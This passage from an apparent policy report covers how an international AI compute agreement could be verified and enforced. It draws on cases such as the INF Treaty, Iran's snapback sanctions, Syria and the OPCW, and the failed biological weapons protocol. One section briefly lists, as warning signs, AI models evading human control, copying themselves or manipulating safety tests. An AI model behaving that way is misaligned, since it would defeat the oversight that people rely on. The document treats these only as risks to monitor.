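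A chip whose licence expires stops working if governments do nothing, whereas sanctions require them to agree to act. Governments could also renew the licence once the violator complied, while a permanent shutdown would leave the violator with nothing to regain.

If the licence lasts 30 days and the other governments discover a violation at a random moment, the chips keep running for another 15 days on average. That is about five times as long as a site with 10,000 chips needs to reach the draft's training limit. A one-day licence would cut that average to 12 hours, but a broken connection or a failed approval server could then stop a country's AI services within a day.

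States have good reason to fear such a system. If the US and China must both sign each renewal, either can switch off the other's chips during an unrelated trade dispute or a war. If one signature is enough, a violator can approve its own chips. A neutral body could solve this only if both governments trusted it and believed nobody could steal its keys. Outside control of a country's chips also becomes more dangerous as its hospitals, banks and armed forces depend more on AI.

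The locks would not affect older chips, which a state that expected enforcement could stockpile. A lock also could not respond to a forbidden training run unless inspectors discovered the run or the chip could report on its work without exposing secrets. States might accept expiring licences for a few very large training sites before accepting them for every AI chip in the country.

### The missile treaty: five years of protest

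In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking it with a new cruise missile. Russia denied this and claimed the same month that American missile launchers violated the treaty, according to a timeline by NTI (2019), an American organisation that works on nuclear security.

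The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* records that the United States repeated its accusation every year until 2018. In March 2017 an American official confirmed that Russia had begun deploying the missile. The United States announced a strategy to counter it that December, and in late 2018 threatened to suspend its own obligations in 60 days. It gave formal notice of withdrawal in February 2019. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) notes that the treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, which was five years after the first public accusation.

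The INF Treaty collapsed even though the United States had detected Russia's violation. For years the United States mainly protested, and its strongest response was to withdraw, which freed both countries from the treaty's missile ban. Russia had already threatened to leave in 2007 over American missile defences in Europe, so losing the treaty may not have been much of a penalty.

The Krasnoyarsk radar dispute ended differently. The United States refused to conclude new strategic arms agreements, as New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* recounts, and so withheld something Moscow still wanted. But Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, put more weight on each side's commitment to arms control than on technical questions. Relations were improving in the late 1980s but getting worse after 2013, and the radar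 had little military value. The two cases alone can't show how much the different penalties mattered.

### Iran: sanctions that return without a vote

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal tried to prevent this kind of delay. The Security Council normally has to vote to impose sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, included a mechanism known as "snapback". If a participant reported a serious breach, the sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution, but could not use its veto to block them.

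The first attempt to use snapback, by the United States in August 2020, failed. The remaining participants in the Iran nuclear deal argued that the United States had lost the right to use it by leaving the deal two years earlier. The UN Secretary-General declined to proceed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026).

On 28 August 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom made another attempt to restore UN sanctions on Iran. *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (Davenport, 2025) reports that they offered to postpone the deadline if Iran resumed talks with Washington, met its inspection obligations and addressed its stock of highly enriched uranium, but concluded that Iran had not engaged seriously with the offer. Only four of the Security Council's 15 members voted to continue sanctions relief, and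 a Chinese and Russian proposal for more time also failed. The sanctions returned on 27 September, including an arms embargo, asset freezes and restrictions on nuclear and missile technology.

The procedure took 30 days, as planned, but the decision to start it took much longer. Inspectors had been reporting breaches since July 2019, but the three governments started the procedure only weeks before the mechanism was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

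Enforcing the sanctions required further decisions that were not automatic. Russia and China argued that the three European countries had no right to trigger snapback. Massoud (2026) reported in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* that by August 2026 the Council had gone eight months without agreeing on who would lead its committees. In September, Russia and China again rejected the legitimacy of the committee overseeing the sanctions, effectively blocking its work, according to *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026).

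The Secretary-General had nominated a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions on Iran, but its members never won approval. On 17 September Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, although 11 of the 15 Security Council members had voted in favour. *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026) reported that by October the United States was seeking a separate multilateral monitoring body.

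The economic effect of snapback is hard to isolate. The World Bank projected that Iran's economy would shrink by 2.3% in 2026 and attributed this to international sanctions, including the UN's, according to Global Sanctions' *UK Parliament Library publishes Iran 2026 outlook briefing* (2026). But RUSI points out that most of the economic pressure already came from American sanctions, which had made companies around the world reluctant to deal with Iran.

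Iran did not return to compliance after the Europeans triggered snapback. It said it would suspend a new arrangement for inspections, though it remained in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, and there are no talks on ending the conflict, according to the House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026). Snapback did not cause all of this, since the 2025 strikes had already disrupted inspections.

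The sanctions are also easier to restore than to remove. The United Nations' *10,001st Meeting* records that one delegate stressed to the Council in September 2025 that diplomacy could still lift them. But lifting them would take a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto, so Iran could not be sure that compliance would end the sanctions.

An AI agreement could copy the reversed vote, though with a much shorter deadline than 30 days. Its drafters would also need to decide in advance who may trigger the penalty, who will monitor it and what the violator must do to end it.

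### Brakes without an accusation

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) suggests agreeing, before anyone breaks a rule, on when to slow down. Wagman formerly chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that fights money laundering. Wagman assumes that Washington and Beijing will not trust each other, but that neither wants AI systems that can copy themselves, evade human control or help someone cause a biological or cyber catastrophe.

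The two governments would agree on early warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models trying harder to manipulate safety tests, or an unusual jump in computing. If the signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, developers would have to slow or pause specified work. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. The aim is to make discovery likely enough, and the consequences of cheating serious enough, that each government has a reason to comply.

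This has a diplomatic advantage over penalties because a government can apply the brake without admitting wrongdoing. If both sides brake together, neither has to fall behind. Wagman's approach also avoids the need to negotiate a permanent speed limit for AI.

However, most of the warning signs would first appear inside the companies. An outsider may notice a large new data centre, but would find it harder to see how much of a laboratory's research its models were doing. A developer that expected to have to pause would have a reason to report less. Governments would also have to judge together whether safeguards were keeping up, and a long argument could delay the pause as it has delayed sanctions. They could reduce that risk by making the pause automatic when a measurable sign, such as the amount of computing, passed an agreed level, and debating the safeguards afterwards.

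## Why must the rules be enforced against everyone alike?

An automatic pause, like any penalty, deters only governments that expect it to apply to them. If the United States and China expected others to overlook their violations, an AI agreement would in practice bind only weaker states, most of which have too few chips to pose much danger.

Enforcement can be consistent in three ways. Consistency across parties means a powerful state faces the same response as a weak one. Consistency over time means a violation has the same consequences next year as today. Consistency across similar breaches means the response depends on what the violator did, including how far a training run exceeded the limit and whether the operator hid it.

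### How exceptions weaken deterrence

In the previous section's example, detection was 80% likely and a response was certain, so the penalty had to exceed only a quarter of the gain from cheating. But if a state has a powerful protector and expects only a 10% chance of a response, its chance of punishment falls to 8% and the penalty has to exceed 11.5 times the gain. If the state is sure that nobody will respond, no penalty can deter it.

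Exceptions also give other states less reason to comply. In the repeated game described earlier, mutual restraint was worth 3 per quarter, undetected cheating 5 and an open race 1. Suppose a state gets 0 if it keeps its promise while its rival cheats with impunity, and it thinks the probability of this is r. At a discount factor of 0.9, keeping its promise is worth:

30(1 − r)

If detection takes a year, cheating is worth 23.8 against an honest rival. Against a rival that is also cheating, it amounts to a permanent race, worth 10. The expected value of cheating is therefore:

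23.8(1 − r) + 10r

The state will keep its promise only if r is below about 38%. If detection takes six quarters, that limit falls to 11%. So a state may cheat even if it expects others to punish it, because it doubts that they would punish its rival.

Inconsistent enforcement over time helps violators more than the average rate of punishment suggests, because they choose when to cheat. If governments punished violations in four years out of five, a state that cheated in a random year would face an 80% chance of punishment. But a state that could tell when other governments were distracted by a war, or needed its help with something else, could wait to cheat until they were unlikely to punish it.

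If similar breaches bring different penalties, developers can't tell which rules matter. A violator can also point to an earlier breach that went unpunished and call its own punishment political.

### Syria's protector

In August 2013, rockets containing the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. Under a deal between the United States and Russia, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and agreed to give up its chemical weapons. The UN Security Council resolved to impose measures if anyone in Syria used such weapons again.

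The attacks continued. In April 2020 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, blamed Bashar al-Assad's government for two sarin attacks in 2017. Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) points out that the attacks came three years after Syria's declared stockpile was destroyed, so the government had either hidden some sarin or made more.

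Russia, Assad's ally, kept the Security Council from acting on its resolution. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over chemical attacks, and later that year Russian vetoes ended a joint UN–OPCW investigation that had been identifying the attackers.

No state has a veto in the OPCW. Its members voted in 2018 to let the organisation identify attackers itself, and in April 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights and some other privileges. This mild penalty came four years after the sarin attacks. According to *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019), the organisation had managed compliance well until the war in Syria, when geopolitical interests polarised its members.

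After an attack on the town of Douma in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead. But according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no member requested one between 1997, when the convention took effect, and July 2025.

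Syria began to cooperate fully only after Assad's government fell in December 2024. Inspectors working with the new authorities found dozens of undeclared munitions, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* recounts how the OPCW restored Syria's rights by consensus in July 2026. Syria's case fits Roberts's finding that determined violators rarely return to compliance without regime change.

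Speaking for Britain in *Statement to the 110th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, Rampling accused Russia itself of growing chemical weapons use in Ukraine and said Ukraine had reported more than 10,000 breaches. These claims come from Russia's opponents. The OPCW (2025) noted at the same session that its staff cannot start an investigation themselves and only member states can take decisive action.

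### Why has nobody requested a challenge inspection?

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. That takes 31 of the Council's 41 members, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. Russia could not have blocked an inspection of Syria without the support of 30 other members, so the voting rule is not the obstacle.

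*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) says that states don't request these inspections when a great power backs the violator. That may explain why nobody has requested one against Syria, but not why nobody has challenged a state without such backing. The OPCW's update suggests another reason, that members have asked for less formal missions instead, in countries including Syria, Iraq, Malaysia and Ukraine. A government might also fear revealing its intelligence sources, provoking a counter-accusation or being wrong in public. The absence of requests doesn't show which of these reasons mattered most.

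Governments also neglect to prepare for a procedure that nobody uses. By May 2025, 51 of the convention's 193 members had not told the OPCW where inspectors could enter their country, and 107 had not told it which radio frequencies inspectors could use.

### France and Germany excuse each other

Powerful states also escape rules that have nothing to do with weapons. Countries that use the euro had agreed to keep their budget deficits within 3% of GDP, and a government that stayed above the limit could eventually be fined. Germany had pushed for strict rules in the 1990s, but by 2003 both Germany and France were over the limit. The European Commission recommended moving both a step closer to penalties.

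On 25 November 2003 the EU's finance ministers failed to reach the majority needed to step up the deficit procedure against France and Germany, and put it on hold. Neither country could vote on its own case, but each could vote on the other's. Portugal, which had exceeded the deficit limit earlier, had already made unpopular cuts to get back under it.

The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the European Court of Justice annulled the ministers' decision to put the procedure on hold. However, the court could not make the ministers vote for the next step, and in 2005 the governments loosened the rules. They had a reasonable economic argument, since spending cuts can make a slump worse, but they changed the rules only after the euro area's two largest economies had broken them.

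During the debt crisis, the EU reversed its voting rule, so that since 2011 a fine proposed by the Commission has taken effect unless a qualified majority of ministers votes against it. This made it harder for ministers to protect each other, but the Commission could still be lenient. In 2016, after Spain and Portugal had failed to correct their deficits, it proposed fines of zero. The Iran deal's snapback mechanism had a similar weakness. Three European governments could restore sanctions without a favourable vote, but they waited six years to start the process.

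### Inspections without an accuser

An agreement could avoid this problem by letting inspections start without a decision by any government. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose this for AI after studying 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Their data come from the Alva Myrdal Centre, which researches disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden.

International organisations provided the inspectors in 47.4% of cases under multilateral treaties, compared with 4.9% under bilateral ones, where the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. The researchers suggest this is because hundreds of states can't easily organise inspections of one another, and because a neutral organisation's findings are harder to dismiss as political. International organisations also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting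 each other.

These figures show what negotiators chose but don't measure how well those choices worked. An AI agreement led by the United States and China but open to everyone would also have features of both kinds of treaty.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new international inspectorate that would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. An anomaly in the computing data would automatically trigger an inspection, and states could also request one. The table compares this proposal with the two procedures described earlier.

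| Procedure | What starts an inspection | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | A request from any member | Three quarters of the Council, without the two states concerned |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | A member's request or the technical body's analysis, followed by Council approval | An objection from the US or China |
| Proposal by Andersson Sundén and colleagues | An anomaly in the monitoring data, or a state's request | Not specified |

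If inspections started automatically, a small country would not have to accuse a large one, and the inspected state would not have to treat the visit as an insult. False alarms would probably be manageable. In the earlier example, requiring two independent tests to agree would leave about three false alarms a year across 100 data centres.

However, somebody has to choose the trigger, and a powerful state could press for a threshold that its own data centres would never reach. The parties would therefore need to publish the threshold in advance and apply it everywhere. A government could also tamper with its electricity data or stop sending them, so missing data would have to count as an anomaly.

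The inspectorate also could not force its way into a site. But a government that refused an inspection triggered by a published rule would find it harder to claim that a rival was harassing it.

### The American and Chinese veto

Scher and colleagues replaced the chemical convention's voting rule with a requirement that their Executive Council act only by consensus. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had broken the agreement. Other countries would have no vote unless those two countries admitted them to the Council, and they could not veto amendments.

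The veto matters most at suspected hidden sites, where a government would be most likely to cheat. The draft provides for continuous monitoring of declared data centres without a Council vote on each site, so the veto matters less there.

The draft partly makes up for this by letting the United States and China each run an independent verification programme. The technical body would have to give both countries all its information, unfiltered. This would prevent either government from suppressing evidence, but it would not get anyone inside a suspected building. Smaller members would also depend on what Washington and Beijing chose to share.

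A state that could not get an inspection approved could still take Protective Actions alone under Article XII. The draft therefore requires more agreement to inspect a suspicious building than to bomb it. A government with uncertain evidence would be tempted to use force when an inspection might have resolved the uncertainty.

A safer draft would make inspections easier to start than attacks. If the Council adopted the chemical convention's rule, neither member could vote in a dispute between them, so every inspection request would go ahead. The draft's cap of 20 challenge inspections a year in each country would limit harassment. The voting rule would expose both governments to unwelcome inspections, and they might refuse to sign without a veto.

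A larger Council could also help, but only if it stopped deciding by consensus, because otherwise each new member would add another veto. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) describes how the IAEA's board reserves 13 of its 35 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology and fills the other 22 by election. It also cites the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members coordinate export controls by consensus, and where Russia has been accused of blocking updates to the control lists.

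Scher and colleagues would allow different monitoring methods at sensitive sites, such as military data centres, and acknowledge that this could look unfair. Treatment would still be equal if inspectors used, for example, cameras at one site and sealed sensors at another, as long as the amount of computing they could miss was equally small at both.

### What about states that never joined?

Members would have little reason to hold back if countries outside the agreement could overtake them. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, developers elsewhere would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

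Countries outside an agreement can weaken it even if they never build a dangerous model. In a separate essay, the MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that members could secretly move research abroad, skilled researchers might emigrate, and foreign companies not bound by the rules could undercut those that follow them. Members would also have to pay to monitor every country that stayed outside.

The team proposes offering member countries access to shared data centres and giving poorer members technical help. Members would refuse to sell chips to non-members and ban imports of their AI services. Denying chips could work well if the United States, China and their allies all took part, because so few companies can make advanced ones. Non-members could still develop better algorithms, although the team thinks these would take many years to make up for a severe shortage of chips.

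An agreement's benefits have to depend on accepting its rules, or outsiders will have no reason to join. Nuclear suppliers made an exception in 2008, when they opened civilian nuclear trade to India at American urging. India had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while most of the treaty's members had given up the right to such weapons partly in return for civilian technology.

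A state can accept the rules without formally joining. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but allows IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement could cover Taiwan's chip factories.

Enforcing the rules against a country that rejects them is harder to justify, because a treaty normally binds only the states that consent to it. The draft nevertheless allows attacks on non-members' AI projects, and its procedure for answering an accusation covers only members. A non-member could therefore be attacked with less chance to correct a mistaken accusation. Members should give non-members the same chance to explain themselves and invite inspectors, because this is fairer and because a false alarm about a non-member could start a war just as easily.

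### When is leniency justified?

States can apply the same rules to everyone without punishing every breach. At the end of 1999, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had not submitted almost a third of the initial declarations they owed. Many of the late members lacked the necessary laws or expertise. The United States was also late to pass its legislation and declare its chemical industry.

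Trapp explains that the OPCW, wanting to avoid hostility, sent help instead of calling such lapses "non-compliance". A plan adopted in 2003 gave countries two years to put the convention into national law, but ten years later 97 of them, about half the membership, had not fully done so. Penalising so many countries would have been impractical, and few of the lapses posed an immediate danger.

It can also be unclear whether a government has broken the rules. Trapp gives the example of a citizen who uses a chemical weapon while fighting abroad. The person's government might have ordered the attack, failed to pass a law against it or had no way to stop it. An AI agreement would raise the same question if an engineer secretly trained a forbidden model on rented chips in another country.

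Even powerful states sometimes deserve leniency. The chemical convention set 2012 as the final deadline for destroying declared weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The 2008 Chemical Weapons Convention Review Conference* (2008) described a suggestion that members prepare for Russia and the United States to miss it. Both countries missed the deadline, and members let them finish under inspection with extra reporting. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. This leniency was more defensible than the protection of Syria, because both countries had declared the weapons and were destroying them openly. Libya, a much weaker state, received the same treatment.

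A final reason for leniency is to keep a violator inside the agreement. The OPCW suspended Syria's privileges but not its obligations, so inspectors still had a legal basis for their work when a cooperative government took over. But this argument favours powerful states, because other members have the most to lose if the United States or China leaves.

Governments can limit that bias by using discretion over penalties but not over inspections. They could agree in advance that a penalty depends on how far a developer exceeded the limit, whether it hid or reported the violation, and whether it had broken the rules before. A company that went 2% over the limit on a training run because of a calculation error, then reported it, might only have to hand over the model and correct its records. A government that kept inspectors out of a suspected data centre could not claim an honest mistake, and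 the consequences should be the same whether the site is in Nevada or Inner Mongolia.

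## What do inspections give away, and when has that prevented agreement?

A government may keep inspectors out even when it has no violation to hide. Between the Gulf War of 1991 and the American invasion of 2003, Iraq repeatedly obstructed UN inspectors looking for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. American officials took this as evidence that Iraq still had such weapons, but it had none and had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996.

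Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that Iraq was protecting information about Saddam Hussein's security. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them. But Saddam also lived there, and the United States was helping opponents who wanted to overthrow him. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites connected to Saddam's security, and in captured recordings his officials discuss whether inspections would endanger the regime.

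Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this danger Iraq would have accepted inspections and the war would not have happened. Their account of Iraq's motives is persuasive, but their claim about the war is less so. Suspicion of Iraq was reasonable, because it had hidden most of its biological programme for years, until Saddam's son-in-law defected. The United States also invaded in March 2003 even though inspectors had entered a presidential palace the previous December.

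### How much access is enough, and how much is too much?

Access that proves compliance can also reveal secrets that a rival could exploit. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off and model it with two states, one of which could secretly arm while the other monitors it.

In each period, an attempt to arm costs the monitored state k and succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, the other state detects it with probability τ, which rises with the access its inspectors have. If it succeeds, everyone finds out, because the state uses its new strength to bargain. S is the largest reward that the agreement can offer for compliance, and G is how much better off the state would be if it armed than if it were caught. With δ as the discount factor, the state complies if:

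δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the reward that a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Together they set a minimum for τ, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. If δ = 0.9, λ = 0.3, S = 2, G = 5 and k = 0.1, the chance of detection has to be at least about 56%. If G is only 3, 14% is enough.

Satellites and spies can sometimes provide the minimum monitoring an agreement needs without help from the monitored state. Otherwise, that state has to admit inspectors, who may learn where its forces are weak. If they learn enough, the monitoring state would gain more by attacking, or by arming itself, than by keeping the agreement. The terms must therefore give the monitoring state at least as much as it could get by exploiting what its inspectors learned. They must also give the monitored state at least as much as it could get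 by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. If these two amounts together exceed the total value of peace, no terms can satisfy both states. This limits how much access inspectors can have, and Coe and Vaynman call that limit the security requirement.

An agreement is possible only if inspectors can get the access they need without revealing enough to make an attack attractive. Suppose they need a 56% chance of detecting a violation, but the access that gives them a 40% chance already makes an attack attractive. Then no level of inspection works, even though both states would prefer an agreement to an arms race.

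In the model, states could always reach an agreement if inspections revealed only whether they were complying, however tempting it was to cheat. They could keep adding inspections until cheating was no longer worthwhile. Even if a cheater could arm quickly and the other state could respond only slowly, the slower state would be no worse off than without an agreement. This is encouraging for AI, where a violation may take days and a response months, but it assumes that restraint doesn't slow the response. A state that had switched off its largest clusters and let its research teams disperse would take longer to respond than if it had never signed.

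### Warships, aircraft and missiles

The arms talks between the two world wars fit the theory well. Large warships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them, and the naval treaties needed no inspections. Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory could switch from civilian to military production. Inspections could have worked, since Allied inspectors had supervised German disarmament after 1918. But Britain refused to accept them at home. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover how far some stocks of war material had dwindled. France, which relied on Britain's promise of help against a German attack, might then have stopped believing it.

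In the early 1980s, the United States proposed that inspectors under a treaty on intermediate-range missiles could visit any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and industrial processes. In 1986 they began working on a narrower plan that would give inspectors access to a single production site. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The two countries signed the INF Treaty the next year.

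Procedures had improved, and Soviet leaders had also decided that inspections would embarrass their military more than weaken it. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985, so their decision would fit Vaynman's later argument that political upheaval at home, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible (summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, 2026).

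Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off therefore arose in important cases, but it did not necessarily cause all of that spending.

### Where does AI belong?

The trade-off between detecting cheating and revealing secrets is harsher for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why with two scales. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones; when it is low, inspectors need more access to detect cheating. The second, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology; when it is high, inspectors checking one activity will see many others. They place 24 military technologies on these scales, including the examples below.

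| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | Production of nuclear material: intrusive inspections that states accept | Biotechnology, drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

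Missile silos are an easy case, but long-range missiles were once hard to distinguish from space rockets. In 1962 American intelligence reported that Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the superpowers agreed to limit the missiles. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the agreement, whereas Vaynman and Volpe emphasise that missiles and space rockets had become easier to tell apart. Both changes probably helped.

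Biotechnology is at the opposite extreme. As Daley points out, the same fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain valuable processes unrelated to weapons. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of low distinguishability and high integration the "dead zone".

They expect AI to end up there too. A military AI system may look like a civilian one until an inspector examines its inner workings. Because so many weapons and products will depend on AI, that examination could expose secrets about all of them. They suggest regulating how states use AI rather than what they build, although other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

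This is convincing for an agreement on military uses of AI, but less so for a cap on training, because inspectors would need to know how large a run was, not whether the customer was military or civilian. Daley places large data centres between silos and biotechnology, because they are easy to see but one cluster may serve commercial customers, permitted research and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about the largest projects, which cost billions of dollars and which inspectors can check without intruding on smaller users.

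A site used only for large training runs might resemble a uranium enrichment plant. Enriching uranium for a power station looks much like enriching it for a bomb, but the plants are few and separate from most other military activity. Governments could achieve similar separation by moving classified work out of declared training sites. That would be expensive, and it would not fully protect a model that the armed forces later adopted, because inspectors might have learned its weaknesses during training.

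AI's place on the scales could also change. In the 1970s it became harder to tell military from civilian spacecraft, because a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The same could happen with data centres if it becomes harder to tell training from inference.

### What could an AI inspection expose?

| Secret | How inspectors might learn it | Who would guard it |
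|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Access to servers or saved checkpoints | The developer, and the state if it relies on the model |
| Training methods | Code, training data, the timing and size of experiments | The developer |
| Customer data | Records of requests and answers | Cloud companies, customers and privacy regulators |
| Intelligence and military work | Jobs on shared chips, or which sites handle classified work | Intelligence agencies and defence ministries |
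| How much compute a state can mobilise | Chip counts, spare capacity, breakdowns and bottlenecks | The government |

If a model's weights leaked, the capability the agreement was supposed to contain would spread, since anyone with a copy can run the model. Even routine records can be revealing. Daley warns that successive reports on chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that records of breakdowns could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine these reports with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers, or store them until better AI could analyse them. A government whose chips were failing might fear inspectors for the same reason the British Admiralty did.

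An attacker could use a complete list of data centres to choose targets. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires members to declare their chips but also permits attacks on AI hardware as a last resort. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the declarations make an attack more effective and so reduce the amount of access that members would accept. They think a similar worry explains why routine monitoring under the 2015 Iran deal covered reactors and centrifuge plants but not military bases.

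Commercial and military secrets need different protection. A company mainly fears that competitors will copy its methods. An agreement can reduce that risk by barring inspectors from working for competitors and punishing leaks, and it can provide compensation if a leak occurs. Governments can also order a reluctant company to cooperate. Compensation can't repair the damage if inspectors expose an informant or a gap in a country's defences, so intelligence agencies will want inspectors kept away from secret military and intelligence work, or limited to measurements that reveal nothing about it.

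Baker and colleagues note that leaks that endanger security have historically mattered more than leaks of trade secrets. In 1967, for example, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage. According to Vaynman and Volpe, the officials cited no security risk beyond the civilian nuclear programme, and West Germany later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The weights of a leading AI model are harder to classify, because the same file could be both a company's most valuable property and part of a weapon.

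### How the biological weapons protocol failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union secretly built a large weapons programme anyway, which defectors exposed. In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol to make cheating harder, and by 2001 they had a draft of more than 200 pages. According to NTI's summary, it provided for random visits to check states' declarations and for investigations of suspected violations.

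More than 50 governments spoke in favour of using the draft as the basis for a decision, but the United States rejected it on 25 July 2001. The negotiations then broke down (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*).

Wasil and colleagues attribute the American decision to concerns about proprietary information. The American negotiator Donald Mahley did raise such concerns in the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). He warned that visitors could infer a product's market and potential profits from a factory's capacity, and learn how a company produced efficiently from the layout of its equipment. American drug companies had been wary of inspections since 1994, when the State Department mishandled a visit by Russian officials to a Pfizer plant. The companies demanded the right to restrict what inspectors could see. The resulting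 concessions weakened the protocol and added to officials' doubts that it would work.

But Mahley also objected on behalf of the American biodefence programme, the most extensive that any participant had described. Declaring all such work would expose a state's defences, but exempting some of it would let a violator hide weapons research behind the exemption. Six weeks after the rejection, news reports revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small germ factory from commercial equipment and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. The government called this work defensive, but foreign inspectors might have disagreed.

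Mahley's broadest objection was that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce useful information, because thousands or tens of thousands of American sites could do relevant work and the list kept changing. If he was right, Coe and Vaynman's assumption that enough access will always reveal cheating may not hold for biology. But the argument also suited a government that wanted to protect its own laboratories. The Arms Control Association reported during the negotiations that others suspected Washington of trying to shorten the list of declared sites for that reason.

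Export controls caused a separate dispute. The Australia Group is an informal club of countries that coordinate limits on exports useful for making chemical and biological weapons. Iran, India, Pakistan and China led an effort to make members of the protocol abolish the group, but the United States refused to consider it.

Ward (2004) argues in *The BWC Protocol* that the negotiations would have failed even without the American rejection, because every government had to agree. Russia wanted the protocol to treat small quantities of germs as legitimate, which Ward suspects would have sheltered an illegal programme. Developing countries wanted technical assistance visits to take priority over random checks, so a year with many requests for help could have had none. The broad support for the chairman's draft is some evidence against Ward's view, but nobody knows whether these governments would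 have dropped their demands.

Commercial secrecy contributed to the failure but probably did not decide it. The US government could have overruled the drug companies more easily than its own defence and intelligence agencies, and perfect protection for trade secrets would not have settled the argument over export controls.

### Why did the chemical industry accept inspectors?

The Chemical Weapons Convention had come into force four years earlier, with regular inspections of private chemical plants. American chemical companies supported it. They had advised the negotiators, and some plants had hosted trial inspections before governments signed the treaty. The industry wanted to distance itself from chemical weapons. It also stood to lose exports if the United States stayed out, because the convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members.

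Chemical plants are easier to inspect than biological ones. Mahley explained that a limited number of plants make the immediate ingredients of chemical weapons, and that these substances are so toxic and corrosive that the plants need recognisable equipment. Vaynman and Volpe add that chemical weapons have only a narrow role in armed forces, so inspections reveal little about other military capabilities. The secrets most at risk were commercial, and companies pressed for rules to protect them.

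These rules include managed access, which lets a host shield unrelated secrets while inspectors investigate a suspected violation. During a challenge inspection, the host may:

- remove confidential papers and cover sensitive equipment;
- log off computers;
- limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain listed chemicals or their breakdown products;
- ask inspectors to choose a random selection of buildings instead of entering them all;
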